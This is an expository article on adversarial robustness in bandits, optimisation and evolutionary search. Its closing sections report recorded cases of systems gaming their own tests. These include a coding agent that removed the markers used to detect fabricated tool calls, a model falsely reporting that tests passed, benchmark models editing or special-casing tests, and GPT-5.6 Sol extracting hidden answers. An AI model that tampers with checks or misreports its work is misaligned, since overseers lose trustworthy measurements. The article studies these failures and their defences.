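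The constants in the proof are too large for a short run. With two arms and 95% confidence, the first epoch would last about 17,000 rounds. BARBAR picks evenly between the arms throughout that epoch, so a run of 10,000 rounds would end before it used anything it had learned.

#### Damage that no algorithm can avoid

The adversary in the advert example can also make the adverts look identical, by moving both click rates to 55%. This costs 0.05 per round. While it continues, no method can do better than guess, and if either advert may be the better one, guessing loses 0.05 clicks per round on average. Each unit of the budget therefore costs the site one click, until the budget is large enough to cover every round. In general, this attack forces an expected regret of at least

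$$\min\left\{C, \; \frac{\Delta T}{2}\right\}$$

in one of the two possible worlds. Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both use arguments of this kind to show that regret must grow in proportion to $C$. For 10,000 rounds and two arms, the formula gives:

| Gap between the arms | Forced regret at $C = 50$ | Forced regret at $C = 5{,}000$ | Regret from guessing every time |
|---|---|---|---|
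| 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, a budget of 50 forces the player to lose only 0.5% of the available reward. If the gap between the arms is 0.01, the same budget hides the better arm for the entire run. A budget of 5,000 makes the scores useless in all three cases.

The player can't work out from the scores how much corruption there was. Two adverts that both show a click rate of 55% may be equally good, or an adversary may be hiding a difference. An algorithm that adapts to an unknown $C$ limits the damage, but the site still can't learn from it how large the damage is.

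#### The best current bounds

Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, remove the factor $K$ from BARBAR's bound. That factor came from epochs whose length depended on the rewards. An adversary who hid the only good arm for one epoch could make the next one about $K$ times as long, and the player would spend most of it on bad arms. Hu and Chen's version, BARBAT, fixes the lengths in advance, and its regret is of order

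$$C + \sum_{\Delta_k > 0} \frac{\log^2 T}{\Delta_k}$$

for long runs. Hu and Chen's comparison credits Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, from *Tsallis-INF* (2018), with a slightly better bound that has $\log T$ in place of $\log^2 T$. That algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem in every round, which takes more computing time.

Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, analyse a simpler algorithm and call its regret of order $K \log T/\Delta + C/\Delta$ asymptotically optimal. The regret is optimal in $T$ and $C$ but not in the gap $\Delta$, and in the advert example $C/\Delta$ is ten times $C$. The proof also requires a learning rate below a limit that depends on $\Delta$, which the player doesn't know at the start.

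These bounds compare arms by their true rewards, which is the right measure for fake clicks. If the adversary changes what the player actually earns, the price of corruption is lower. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, measures regret in changed rewards and considers a player who sees the results of all $N$ options after each round. The best possible regret is then of order

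$$\frac{\log N}{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{C \log N}{\Delta}}.$$

It grows with the square root of $C$ because choosing the wrong option does no harm when an adversary has made the two equally good.

#### An adversary who sees the choice first

Corruption does more damage if the adversary can wait to see which arm the player drew. Suppose one of ten arms always returns 1, the others return 0, and the corruption budget is $C = 50$. An adversary who must act before the draw can make every arm return 0.5 for 100 rounds, and the player loses 90 in reward on average. An adversary who acts after the draw can report 0 whenever the player picks the good arm, using none of the budget in other rounds. The player then has to pick the good arm 51 times to discover it, and even the most efficient search wastes about 230 rounds on the other arms on average.

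Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study this stronger adversary in problems where $d$ numbers describe each arm and the reward is a linear function of them. Apart from logarithmic factors, their algorithm has a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{dT \log K} + dC,$$

even if another adversary chooses the true rewards. A lower bound from 2021 shows that the term $dC$ is unavoidable, including when the $d$ arms have nothing in common and each number describes only one of them. So the factor that Hu and Chen removed can't be removed here. Di and Gu's algorithm also has to know $C$ in advance.

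### Function values that are slightly wrong

A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. With exact values, a search can find the minimum to any reasonable accuracy in a polynomial number of queries. Now suppose an adversary can change every value by up to $\delta$, with no limit on the total error. Querying the same point again returns the same wrong value, so averaging doesn't help.

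A linear function is enough to show the danger. Let $f(x) = -v \cdot x$, where $x$ is a point in a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions and $v$ is an unknown unit vector. The lowest value is −1, at $x = v$. If the values are exact, 10,000 queries, one along each axis, reveal $v$ completely.

The adversary reports 0 wherever the true value is between −0.1 and 0.1, and reports the true value everywhere else. In so many dimensions, almost every point is nearly at right angles to $v$, so almost every true value is within that range. The chance that a particular query's true value falls outside it is below $2e^{-50}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-22}$. Even a search that makes $10^{20}$ queries has at most a 4% chance of getting a nonzero answer. This adversary is oblivious, since it fixes the false function before the search begins.

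Much smaller errors can defeat a search if the function is less simple. *Information-Theoretic Upper Bounds for Deterministic Noise in Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2023) summarises the main results. Yaron Singer and Jan Vondrák proved lower bounds on the number of queries that convex optimisation needs when the function values contain errors. Belloni, Liang, Narayanan and Rakhlin showed that polynomially many queries are enough if the error is at most of order $\varepsilon/n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy the search must reach and $n$ is the number of dimensions. Their method is simulated annealing, a random walk that accepts uphill steps less and less often.

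Yuanzhi Li and Andrej Risteski then located the threshold up to logarithmic factors. If the function's slope is at most $M$ and the domain has radius $R$, the largest tolerable error is about

$$\max\left\{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{n}\,MR}, \; \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\right\}.$$

Somewhat below this level, a polynomial-time method works on well-shaped domains such as a ball. Somewhat above it, no polynomial number of queries is enough in general. With $M = R = 1$ and constants ignored, the threshold is:

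| Dimensions | Accuracy of 0.1 | Accuracy of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

The values must therefore be about a hundred times as precise as the answer in 100 dimensions, and a thousand or ten thousand times as precise in 10,000 dimensions. The threshold does not apply to random noise, which a search can reduce by repeating its queries.

### Weights that change at every step

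In evolutionary search, an adversary can change the fitness function drastically at every step without stopping progress, as long as each bit of a candidate has one value that improves fitness under every version of the function.

The standard example is BinVal, which scores a string of $n$ bits by its value as a binary number, so each bit is worth more than all the later bits combined. *Large Population Sizes and Crossover Help in Dynamic Environments* (2020) analyses Dynamic BinVal, which puts the bits in a new random order of importance every round. A harsher version lets an adversary choose the order after seeing the current string. The string of all 1s scores highest in every version.

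The simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1)-EA, keeps one string. At each step it makes a copy, flips each bit with probability $c/n$, scores both strings with the current function, and keeps the better one. (It has to score the old string again each time, because a score from an earlier function would mean nothing.)

Suppose the string has ninety 1s and ten 0s, and the copy gains one 1 but loses three. If the adversary puts the gained position first in the order of importance, the copy wins even though it has only eighty-eight 1s. So the adversary can make the algorithm accept any copy that gains at least one 1, however many it loses, but not a copy that has only lost 1s, because such a copy scores lower under every order.

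Progress therefore depends on how many 1s an accepted copy loses on average. For a string with ninety 1s out of 100, the expected change per step under this attack is:

| Average number of flipped bits, $c$ | Expected change in the number of 1s |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.028 |
| 1 | +0.014 |
| 2 | −0.129 |

At $c = 2$, the algorithm tends to move away from the optimum until its current solution has only about sixty-eight 1s, then stays near that level.

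*Self-adjusting Population Sizes for the (1, λ)-EA on Monotone Functions* (2022) gives general bounds for this kind of adversary. The function may change at every step in response to the current string, as long as turning a 0 into a 1 always raises the score. The (1+1)-EA then finds the optimum in expected time $O(n \log n)$ if $c < 1$ and $O(n^{3/2})$ if $c = 1$.

Kaufmann, Larcher, Lengler and Sieberling studied the order that does the most harm at each step. While most bits are 0, this order puts the positions of the current 1s first, so the algorithm rejects any copy that loses one of them. Once most bits are 1, it puts the positions of the 0s first, as in the example. *The (1 + 1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that this function, Switching Dynamic BinVal, minimises expected progress among all changing functions of this type, and that the (1+1)-EA still solves it in $\Theta(n^{3/2})$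 steps. The adversary therefore slows the search but does not make its running time exponential. At $n = 100$, $n^{3/2}$ is 1,000, compared with about 460 for $n \ln n$.

$c$ has a limit even without an adversary. With random orders, the (1+1)-EA also needs exponential time when $c$ is above a threshold, which a calculation like the one above puts at about 1.59. *Runtime analysis of the (mu+1)-EA on the Dynamic BinVal function* (2020) notes that even some functions that never change take exponential time if $c$ is too large. A designer who expects the weights to change can mutate less, which also reduces the risk of exponential time on a fixed function.

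This depends on the weights being positive. An adversary who could give a bit a negative weight could reward the algorithm for losing 1s and lead it to any string. It would not be enough for the functions to share an optimum, because a function can give the string of all 1s the highest score and still reward the loss of 1s everywhere else.

### Opponents who remember

Ordinary regret can be misleading when the adversary reacts to past choices, as the first section showed. It can even be lower for the worse of two strategies.

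Suppose a shop can keep its price or undercut a competitor. In any one round, keeping the price brings a loss of 0.3 and undercutting a loss of 0.2. But if the shop undercut in the previous round, the competitor retaliates, which adds 0.5 to either loss. Over a long run, the averages per round are:

| Strategy | Loss | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the price | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
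| Always undercut | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |

Undercutting always looks better by 0.1 under ordinary regret, which leaves out the retaliation. The policy regret of Arora and colleagues includes it. If $f_t$ gives the loss in round $t$ as a function of all the player's actions so far, and the player's actions are $X_1, \ldots, X_T$, policy regret is

$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \ldots, X_t)\right] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y, \ldots, y).$$

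*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. It doesn't in this example, because the shop that always keeps its price has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret grows every round.

#### Unlimited memory

The first section described a trap in which the adversary punishes one particular first action for the rest of the game. Choosing the first action at random reduces the player's expected loss but can't eliminate it. With $k$ actions, at least one has a probability of $1/k$ or more, and an adversary who knows the algorithm can punish that one. Over 10,000 rounds with ten actions, the expected policy regret is at least about 1,000. It grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, because no later action can undo the first.

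Arora and colleagues also describe a less artificial adversary. It targets EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that keeps a probability for each arm and lowers it when the arm does badly. The adversary runs its own copy of EXP3 on the player's results and sets each arm's loss equal to that arm's current probability. The player's probabilities then even out, and with two arms the player loses about half a point per round forever. A player who stuck to one arm would do much better, because after each loss the adversary's copy would lower that arm's probability and therefore its future losses.

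#### Limited memory

Against an adversary who remembers only the last $m$ actions, the player can use the blocks of repeated actions described in the first section. If each block lasts $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ greater than $m$, and the original algorithm has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the version with blocks is at most

$$\tau R\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

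Longer blocks raise the first term because they leave fewer opportunities to learn, while shorter blocks raise the second because the adversary spends a larger share of each block reacting to the previous one.

For EXP3 with two arms and 10,000 rounds, the recommended block is about ten rounds long, and the main term of the bound is about $990(m + 1)$. If the adversary remembers one action, policy regret is at most roughly 2,000. If the adversary remembers ten actions, the bound exceeds 10,000, which is more than the player could lose, so the guarantee is useful only in longer runs.

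The rate depends on the kind of problem as well as on the memory:

| Problem | Policy regret, for a fixed memory $m$ |
|---|---|
| Finite set of arms | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Continuous actions, linear losses | $T^{3/4}$, or about $T^{2/3}$ if the player knows $m$ |
| Continuous actions, convex losses | $T^{4/5}$ |

Knowing $m$ helps because the player can ignore the first $m$ rounds of each block, when the adversary is still reacting to the previous block's action. Arora and colleagues had no lower bounds to show whether these rates were the best possible. In 2014, Ofer Dekel, Jian Ding, Tomer Koren and Yuval Peres proved that for a finite set of arms, $T^{2/3}$ can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors, even if the adversary remembers only one previous action.

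### Which limit does the work

Each model takes away one of the adversary's powers and leaves it free in other ways:

| Model | What the adversary can't do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits with a corruption budget | Change the rewards by more than $C$ in total | Make large changes in the rounds it chooses |
| Convex optimisation with false values | Change any value by more than $\delta$ | Change every value, permanently |
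| Adversarial Dynamic BinVal | Make a 0 better than a 1 | Reorder the importance of all bits at every step |
| Opponents with limited memory | React to actions more than $m$ rounds old | Set any losses between 0 and 1 |

With only two adverts to compare, a limit on each error protects the player better than a limit on the total. In the advert example, an error of less than 0.05 in each average click rate can never make the worse advert look better, even if it lasts for all 10,000 rounds and adds up to nearly 500. If only the total were limited, to 500, the adversary could get the better advert dropped within the first hundred rounds.

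The opposite is true of the tilted surface in 10,000 dimensions. An adversary that can change every value by up to 0.1 defeats a search that makes $10^{20}$ queries. If the adversary instead has a total budget of 50, and the search can repeat its queries, the search can query each axis 199 times and take the median answer. To shift a median by a given amount, the adversary has to falsify at least 100 of those answers by at least that amount, so it can shift the 10,000 medians by at most 0.5 in total. The estimated direction is then within 30 degrees of the true one, so about two million queries are enough to find a point with a value below −0.86, when the lowest possible value is −1. Limiting the adversary's memory would not help, because the false values do not depend on earlier queries.

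## Recorded cases of systems altering or exploiting their own tests

Someone who fakes clicks on adverts has different aims from the website's owner, but a score can fail in much the same way without such an adversary. A search keeps whatever raises the score, so if breaking the test is easier than doing the task, it will tend to break the test.

A candidate can get a high score without doing what the designer wanted, either by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule as written or by changing the scoring code or the reference answers. A designer can usually find out which has happened by scoring the candidate again with a clean copy of the test that it can't reach. The score will drop if it came from an altered test, but not if it came from a flaw. Keeping the test out of the candidate's reach therefore prevents alterations but doesn't fix flaws.

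### Evolutionary search

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. Several concern GenProg, an automated program repair tool. In one project, the score rewarded programs whose output was close to the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but manual inspection showed that they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was no correct output to compare against.

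The deletion changed the test for the whole population, since the other programs then got full marks too. The program responsible had no advantage over those that ran after it, but a single mutation was enough to do the damage, even without selection favouring deletion. This fits the corrupted-reward model. Running the tests again would not have helped, and the researchers discovered the problem only because they had a second source of information, their own reading of the programs.

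GenProg also exploited gaps in its tests. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another project, the score limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A clean copy of the tests would have given these programs the same scores, because GenProg had not altered the tests. They left out part of what the researchers wanted, such as a sorted list with the same contents as the original. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually got working repairs in all these cases by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

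A revised fitness function can also be exploited. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored creatures by how high they lifted the block that had started lowest. Some scores rose almost tenfold, but watching the creatures showed that they were falling over rather than jumping. They had a heavy head on top of a long pole, and the foot of the pole swung up into the air as they toppled.

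#### Programs that behaved differently during the test

Charles Ofria's experiment resembles the emissions test. He wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

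Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, so the inputs no longer distinguished the two. This slowed the increase but didn't stop it, because some programs performed the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster. Requiring mutants to pass ten independent trials would have let through only about one such mutant in a thousand. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors. This directly measured what Ofria cared about, so passing the separate test no longer brought any benefit.

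Under the falsification model, the first version of the test was very easy to falsify. Randomising the inputs made them impossible to recognise, but some of the faster programs still passed because the test relied on a single noisy measurement.

#### What the anecdotes can support

These accounts show that such failures happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues put out a call for surprising stories and published a selection from 90 submissions, so their collection leaves out the many searches that went as planned.

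Subtle failures are probably missing from the record too. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for a system that stops aircraft on a carrier, and became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The evolved software applied forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. A flaw that improved scores by a few per cent would have been much easier to miss.

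### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents. Each agent is a program built around a language model and can rewrite its own code. The system tests every new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of the versions that can still edit code.

In one experiment, researchers tried to stop the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fabricating tool use. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of running the command. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

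To detect fabricated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. They then searched for those markers in the text the model wrote itself, because a model that imitated a tool call would copy the markers too. Agents could earn up to one point for avoiding fabrication and, once they did, another for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three programming tasks, so the maximum was 2.

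During a run of 150 iterations, one agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had stopped writing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. With no markers to copy, the model could keep fabricating tool calls undetected. The second-best agent had made real progress and scored 1.67, so a search based on score alone would have selected the wrong agent. Zhang and colleagues identified the problem and published the code change, but they do not report fixing the check.

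A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured log format, which is routine cleanup, so it may not have been an attempt to deceive anyone. The search would have rewarded the change whether or not it was meant to deceive.

This case could be classed as either exploiting the test or altering it. The checking functions were hidden from the agent and stayed the same. Only the log they read had changed, which makes this falsification. But the markers existed only for the check, so it is just as reasonable to call the code that wrote them part of the test, and its removal tampering. On either description, the weakness was that part of the measurement depended on code the candidate could edit. Falsification then takes almost no effort, and in Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, a test provides no information when falsification is effortless and undetectable. Counting tool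 calls outside the agent's code would have prevented this.

Zhang and colleagues also report that agents gamed the score more often when the checking functions were visible. They give no rates, so it is hard to say how much hiding the functions helped.

### AlphaEvolve's verifiers

Candidates in AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, so flaws in it are the main concern. Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in their mathematical experiments. One cause was that the verifier checked conditions only at selected points when they had to hold everywhere. Another was unreliable answers from cheap language models.

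For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 1,001 evenly spaced points. A function can equal 1 at each of those points and −1 halfway between them. As in maximin search with a sample of tests, the search tends to find functions whose worst points the sample missed.

A finer grid still leaves small gaps where the function could be negative, but a limit on the function's slope can rule this out. If the points are 0.001 apart and the slope never exceeds 10, a function can fall by at most 0.005 between a grid point and the middle of the gap. A verifier that requires a value of at least 0.005 at every grid point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative, though it also rejects some valid functions that come close to zero.

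Georgiev and colleagues conclude that evaluation environments need careful design, but they describe the cheating only in general terms and don't count the cases. Mathematics has an advantage over most fields because people can check a finished construction without the verifier that guided the search. For one of AlphaEvolve's constructions, two other AI systems produced a proof and translated it into a form a computer could verify.

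### Cheating rates on impossible tasks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often language models exploit tests by giving the models tasks they couldn't complete honestly. The researchers took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, the correct answer for an input was 2, but the changed test expected 3. The researchers instructed the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. A solution that passed must therefore have violated the specification, so the pass rate served as a cheating rate.

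One version of the benchmark changes the expected result of a single test, and the other keeps the original test and adds a second that contradicts it. Each version has 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter problems. A language model wrote the changes. For the software projects, the researchers removed any task whose tests passed with the original solution or with no solution.

The study covered eight models, which had up to ten attempts at each task and learned which tests had failed after each attempt. GPT-5's results show how much the rate depended on the set-up:

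| Tasks | Changed tests | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects | Single change | Strict | 76% |
| Software projects | Contradictory pair | Strict | 54% |
| Software projects | Contradictory pair | Looser | 66% |
| Software projects | Contradictory pair | Strict, with the option to flag a problem and stop | 9% |
| Short problems | Single change | Strict | 2.9% |
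| Short problems | Contradictory pair | Strict | 1% |
| Short problems | Contradictory pair | Loose | 92% |

On software projects with contradictory tests and strict instructions, o3 cheated 49% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. Giving the models the option to stop reduced o3's rate to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1's. More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

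The rates for contradictory pairs are probably the better evidence of gaming. When only one test has changed, an ordinary program can pass by doing what the test expects, and a model may write such a program because it takes the test as the better guide to what the user wants. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.1 justified following a changed test as a way to stay compatible with older code, and they say it is unclear whether the model had misunderstood the task. To pass a contradictory pair, a program usually has to give two different answers to the same question, which is hard to do by accident.

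#### How the models passed

The models used four methods, which correspond to different formal models:

- Editing the tests is tampering in the plainest sense.
- Special-casing means writing code that recognises a test and returns whatever that test expects. This is falsification, like the car software that recognises an emissions cycle.
- Recording earlier calls lets a program answer the same question differently the second time. It exploits the test's assumption that a program behaves consistently.
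- Redefining equality means returning an object that claims to be equal to anything. The test file stays the same, but the comparison in it now runs code that the candidate supplied, so this is tampering even though nobody has edited the test.

On software projects with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of cases.

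#### Read-only and hidden tests

These differences affect how well read-only tests can protect against cheating. If Claude Opus 4.1 did not switch to other methods, making the tests read-only would reduce its cheating rate from 50% to roughly 10% or less. GPT-5 used methods other than editing in at least 42% of its cheating, so its rate would stay above about 23%. Both estimates are rough because the shares come from runs with two different sets of tools. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, read-only tests were indeed particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, but they didn't stop special-casing or redefined equality.

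Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, because a model that can't see what a test expects has no answer to copy. Most of the few solutions that still passed seemed to have been written to handle unexpected tests in general. But the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks without visible tests, because tests help honest programmers too. Making the tests read-only avoided this loss.

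Every task in the benchmark is impossible, so the rates measure how often the models cheat when honest work can't succeed, not how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. There is some evidence that cheating happens on ordinary tasks too. Zhong and colleagues used other language models as monitors to look for cheating on the unchanged benchmarks, read some of the flagged solutions, and found that most were real attempts to cheat. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the known cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on software projects.

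### Three time horizons for one model

Hidden tests protect a score only while the system being tested can't see them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, but doesn't publish the rate. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating.

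In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to obtain answer keys. An adversary with this aim resembles the attacker in a security game, who studies the defender's habits before choosing a target.

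METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it had detected cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
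|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model makes five attempts at very long tasks: one succeeds honestly, one fails honestly and three involve cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so the choice of rule can decide whether the model appears able to handle such tasks. Discarding such attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

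Each treatment assumes something about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that the model could have. Discarding the run assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated were as hard for it as similar tasks. The scores can't show which assumption is right, just as the displays in the corrupted-reward model couldn't distinguish world 1 from world 2. Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower limit, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success.

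METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading systems. This is the same remedy as cross-checking in the corrupted-reward model, although some of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating.

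OpenAI also had some control over the report. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

METR is somewhat reassured by how overtly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect more serious problems. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less. That could mean developers had trained the model not to cheat or had trained it to avoid detection, and METR says a normal evaluation before release can't establish which.
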